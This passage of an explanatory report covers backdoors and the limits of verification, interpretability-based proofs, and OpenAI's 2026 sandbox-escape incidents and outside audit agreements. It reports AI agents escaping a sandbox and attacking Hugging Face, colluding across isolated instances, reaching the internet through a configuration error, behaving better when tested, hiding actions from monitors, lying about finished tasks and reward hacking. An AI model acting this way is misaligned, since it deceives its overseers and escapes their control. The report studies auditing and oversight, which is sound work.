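Undetectable backdoors also limit what verifiers can certify. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, but a dishonest developer can add an undetectable backdoor that lets a small change to any input flip the classifier's answer. A correct verifier must not certify the backdoored classifiers. If it were also fast and certified the honest ones, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which was assumed not to exist. So a fast and correct verifier could certify almost none of the honest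 classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle in their 2022 paper, although their white-box proof covers only the two simple kinds of model.

For language models, the requirement is also hard to state. A $1,000 error in someone's income is easy to define, but changing one word of a prompt can reverse its meaning. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore certifies behavior inside the model. It bounds how an attention head distributes its attention under small changes to a given input, for example whether the same tokens continue to receive the most. The paper reports doing this for pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An auditor could use such a certificate to show that an observed mechanism isn't peculiar to one exact input, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer stays the same.

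### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Local robustness concerns the inputs close to one example. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove how accurate a model is across all its possible inputs. Running the model on every input would prove this, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible four-token prompts.

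A compact proof avoids most of this work by using an explanation of how the model operates. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and calculates an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. A wrong explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy or lengthen the proof, not make the guarantee false.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They studied the weights and found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. If one number is larger than another by 1, it gets about 3.4 times as much attention.

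The models can receive 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, different inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, and the table shows the averages for three of them. The number of arithmetic operations measures the length of the proof.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation; runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷, or about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
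| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths; checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models' actual accuracy is the same in each case.

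The guarantee falls because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. The rule "attend to larger numbers and copy" describes most of what the weights do, but it leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. In practice this noise hardly affects the answers. But without a reason why it can't add up, the proof has to count an input as wrong whenever the worst possible combination of noise could change the answer. With one cruder way of bounding the noise, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%.

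This problem resembles the widening ranges in formal verification and is the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability research wouldn't solve the problem. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case, but such arguments would no longer be guarantees.

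Compact proofs can still help test explanations. For proofs of equal length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher in models that the explanation fitted more closely. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks but had left much of the internal structure unexplained. A fuller explanation gave good guarantees for a large share of the networks, and many of the networks where it failed turned out to work differently. An auditor who relied only on examples could easily have missed this.

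People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, which splits the activations of several layers into one shared set of features. The proof treats the features as if they acted separately, so any interaction between them adds to the error. The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The errors were small enough to give useful guarantees about a single MLP layer, but not about the whole model. When the crosscoder was trained to reduce interactions, keeping only the strongest feature for each unit preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% without this training. But Llama 3.1 70B has about 2,000 times as many weights as this model, and more than 8 million times as many as the models of Gross and colleagues.

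Even a good guarantee of average accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor. The cubic proof guarantees the right answer on 95.3% of 16.8 million inputs, which leaves nearly 800,000 that the model could get wrong. Those could include a dozen inputs that trigger a backdoor. To rule that out, an auditor would have to check the model's answer to every input, and only brute force does that among the three proofs in the table.

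## Audits carried out inside AI companies

Mathematical guarantees don't yet extend to models as large as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell. To learn about these models' internals, outsiders depend on the companies' own experiments and, since July 2026, on a few researchers whom OpenAI has allowed to work on its premises.

### Tests that developers run themselves

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with customers. Anthropic investigated this in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document it published with the model in 2025. Its researchers altered the model's internal representations of being tested and measured how its behaviour changed. In some cases, suppressing these representations made the model misbehave more often, so some of its good behaviour in tests probably depended on them.

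Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios normally and in 6% when researchers suppress its representation of being tested. The 1% probably underestimates how often it would misbehave with customers, but the 6% could be too high because the edit may also have damaged something else. To check the result, an outsider would make the same edit with random directions and see whether misbehaviour also rose.

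No outsider could repeat this experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because it requires changing the model's activations and Anthropic keeps the weights private. A researcher could try the method on an open model such as Llama, but that would test the method, not Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 4.5. The claim therefore can't reach the highest grade of causal evidence, which requires a second team to repeat the work.

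OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors its models during training and internal use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In later layers, other AI models review the monitored model's reasoning and actions and can call in a person.

OpenAI tested the expanded system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape. In the original incident, the agents didn't reach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later. But OpenAI already knew about this attack when it expanded the system, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would detect new kinds of attacks.

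A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, since other layers of the system could have flagged the behavior without them. An auditor could test this by replaying the same records with the probes switched off.

### From queries to visits

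Until the summer of 2026, outside evaluators of OpenAI's models mostly worked through an API. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks. This access is close to AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

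OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Their evidence was the record of what the agents had written and done, and they did not query the main model involved.

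The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. To read everything in six eight-hour days, the three investigators would each have had to read about eight items a minute, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

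This weakness affects some findings more than others. A person can check a count of messages by classifying a random sample and comparing the results with the AI agents' classification. The investigators also concluded that the attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This is a causal claim about the model, based on text the model had produced. To test it, they could have run the same model in the same situation many times, told it how the scorer worked in half of the runs, and compared how often it attacked. With access to activations, they could also have suppressed features related to the scorer. Both experiments require running the model.

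A second exercise overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, where they worked on company devices that never left the building.

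The auditors found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from the monitoring system. Finding them required outside-the-box access. An auditor who only queried the model could easily have missed them, and reading the model's weights probably wouldn't have helped, because the flaws were in the software around the model.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

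METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system only as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI's internal test, which replayed the Hugging Face records, used the expanded system, so readers can't use the outside review and the internal test to check each other.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had just made a similar promise. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of these principles is that developers should get time to fix findings before publication.

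OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls "embedded assessors". In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says the assessors can get access to saved model versions (checkpoints), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on the assessment.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms for each assessor at length. The table combines these terms with the assessors' own announcements.

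| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; relevant training data; test results; monitoring systems; some researchers | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, with possible redactions |
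| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs from checkpoints; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope | OpenAI promises reports from the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |
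| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal signals from training runs | Continues as a collaboration | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Apollo Research has the clearest list of claims to test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or later models, under control. As quoted by Zvi, OpenAI claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

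Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo can search the training records for tasks where a model earned a reward by getting around a restriction, then test checkpoints from before and after that stage of training. The second claim is that a behaviour is absent, so the evidence for it can only be as good as the tests. The third depends on the logs of internal use being complete. If a model avoided monitoring, the logs might contain no trace of it, and the METR and Redwood pilot showed that this was possible in the older system.

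The fourth claim may be getting harder to establish. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so that they can compute for longer before writing each token of their chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable, but may leave less of their reasoning in words. Apollo could measure how often the monitors catch models trained or instructed to subvert controls. But if more of the reasoning happens in activations, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it, and Apollo would need probes or interventions to find out how much. OpenAI's list of what Apollo will get includes checkpoints, but doesn't specify whether Apollo can read or change activations.

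Apollo's right to publish is fairly strong. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI confirms the statement in writing or Apollo establishes the same thing independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

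METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run.

Access to checkpoints lets METR find out when a behaviour appeared, which is hard to learn from the finished model. Suppose two successive checkpoints each lie about completing a task in 1% of trials, and the next one does so in 8%. METR could then search the training transcripts between the second and third checkpoints for tasks that rewarded such lies. Finding them would be good evidence about the origin of the behaviour, but showing that they caused it would require repeating that stretch of training without them. OpenAI describes the access as "sampling" checkpoints, which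 suggests that METR can collect their answers but not necessarily inspect their weights.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR had suggested a broad survey of misalignment and had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. Even a thorough report on this run will support only a narrow conclusion, because a model could behave well throughout the run and a different model could still cause the next incident.

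The nonprofit Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and use some of their own tools and tests. They can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

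Checking a company's tests can be more useful than running one more test on its latest model, because the company will use the same tests on later models. Transluce could see whether OpenAI's tests catch a model that is known to deceive, and whether they wrongly flag a harmless one. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test's specific settings.

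Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, so its public report could leave out the riskiest model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the wider organisation.

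Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks.

### Goodfire and the models' internals

Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting neural networks, is the only one of the four whose main task is to read what a model computes. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, investigate undesired behaviour and improve alignment. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, describes the focus as "model forensics". Goodfire will analyse the model's internal computations during training for known risks and anomalies that ordinary monitoring could miss.

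This is deeper access than outside evaluators have usually had to a closed model. If a deception probe's score rose sharply halfway through a training run, Goodfire could look at what the model was learning at that point. It could then suppress the direction the probe had found and see whether the model became more honest. An evaluator who could only query the finished model could not do either.

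However, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Goodfire says it will publish some findings as the work progresses. As OpenAI describes it, the work has a general objective but, unlike Apollo's, no specific claim to confirm or reject. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make the models safer, but it isn't a third-party audit in the usual sense.

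Debugging a model can also make later audits harder. Suppose Goodfire finds a direction that represents deception, and OpenAI adjusts the training until a probe for that direction stops responding. The model may have become more honest, or it may now represent deception in some other way. An auditor can't use the probe to tell which happened, because OpenAI has used it as a target. The auditor would need a second probe that wasn't used in training, and evidence that it still detects deception in the new model.

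With the same access, Goodfire could do something closer to an audit. OpenAI could state, for example, that a particular training run did not increase deception as measured by probes that Goodfire kept secret. Goodfire would estimate the probes' error rates on models with planted lies and on harmless models, run the probes on checkpoints from the start and end of training, and publish the comparison regardless of the result. Outsiders would still have to trust Goodfire, but they would have a specific result to question.

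Goodfire's business ties make that trust harder to earn. IT之家 cites a report by The Information that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while investigating its safety incidents. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying the company for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. The two companies did not agree on a sale, and Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

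OpenAI doesn't own Goodfire, because Goodfire declined the offer, but it is a potential customer and perhaps still a potential buyer. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among the participants in an April 2025 funding round, and The Information puts its stake at $1 million. Although that is only 2% of the round, the Illinois audit law bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, so Goodfire probably couldn't serve as Anthropic's auditor under that law while Anthropic owns shares in it.

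Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. Unpaid assessors may still want to stay on good terms with a company because they need its permission to return. Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI on studies of training meant to stop models from scheming. That experience is useful, but Apollo may now have to judge whether methods it helped test have worked.

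### Employee-like access

The main criticism of the agreements is that they don't give the assessors what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the scopes are very narrow and only two of the four assessors seem really able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

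A company's Slack messages could show whether it made a false safety statement in good faith, which a model's weights can't. Slack also contains trade secrets and private conversations, so a company has grounds to refuse unlimited access. It could instead let assessors use a company computer to search the channels about a particular safety decision, the way METR and Redwood searched internal code.

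OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part in the assessment, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to warn the assessors about a manager would risk exposing herself. The European Commission's rules for evaluating general-purpose models let a provider object to an expert but not veto her.

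Recent dismissals may make employees even more cautious. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Mikita Balesni says it accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang says it told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email, which she says she did by accident and reported within minutes. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns.

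Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees may now be unsure how much they can safely tell an assessor. That weakens any conclusion based on interviews, because silence could mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to speak.

Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures and commitments. That is the main question auditors will have to answer in Illinois from 2028. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what investigators examine or set different terms for each one.

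OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing "cool off periods". AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, which would explain the company devices and some of the screening.

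These are good reasons to control how assessors work, but security alone doesn't explain why METR's next assessment covers a single training run. METR's researchers had already worked securely on OpenAI's premises in the summer. Limited staff and time may be part of the reason, since surveying every model would take far longer. OpenAI could make its position more convincing by publishing the date by which it intends to provide the access Altman promised.

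Still, the new terms improve on the earlier ones. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and in the summer pilot the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work. If OpenAI won't show Transluce the results of a test, for example, readers will know that a favourable report doesn't cover that test.

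The first reports will show how OpenAI uses its right to request redactions. Transluce's six weeks on site should end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months should end in March at the earliest. Some evidence may also come out in court. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state could ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the internal messages that the assessors can't read.
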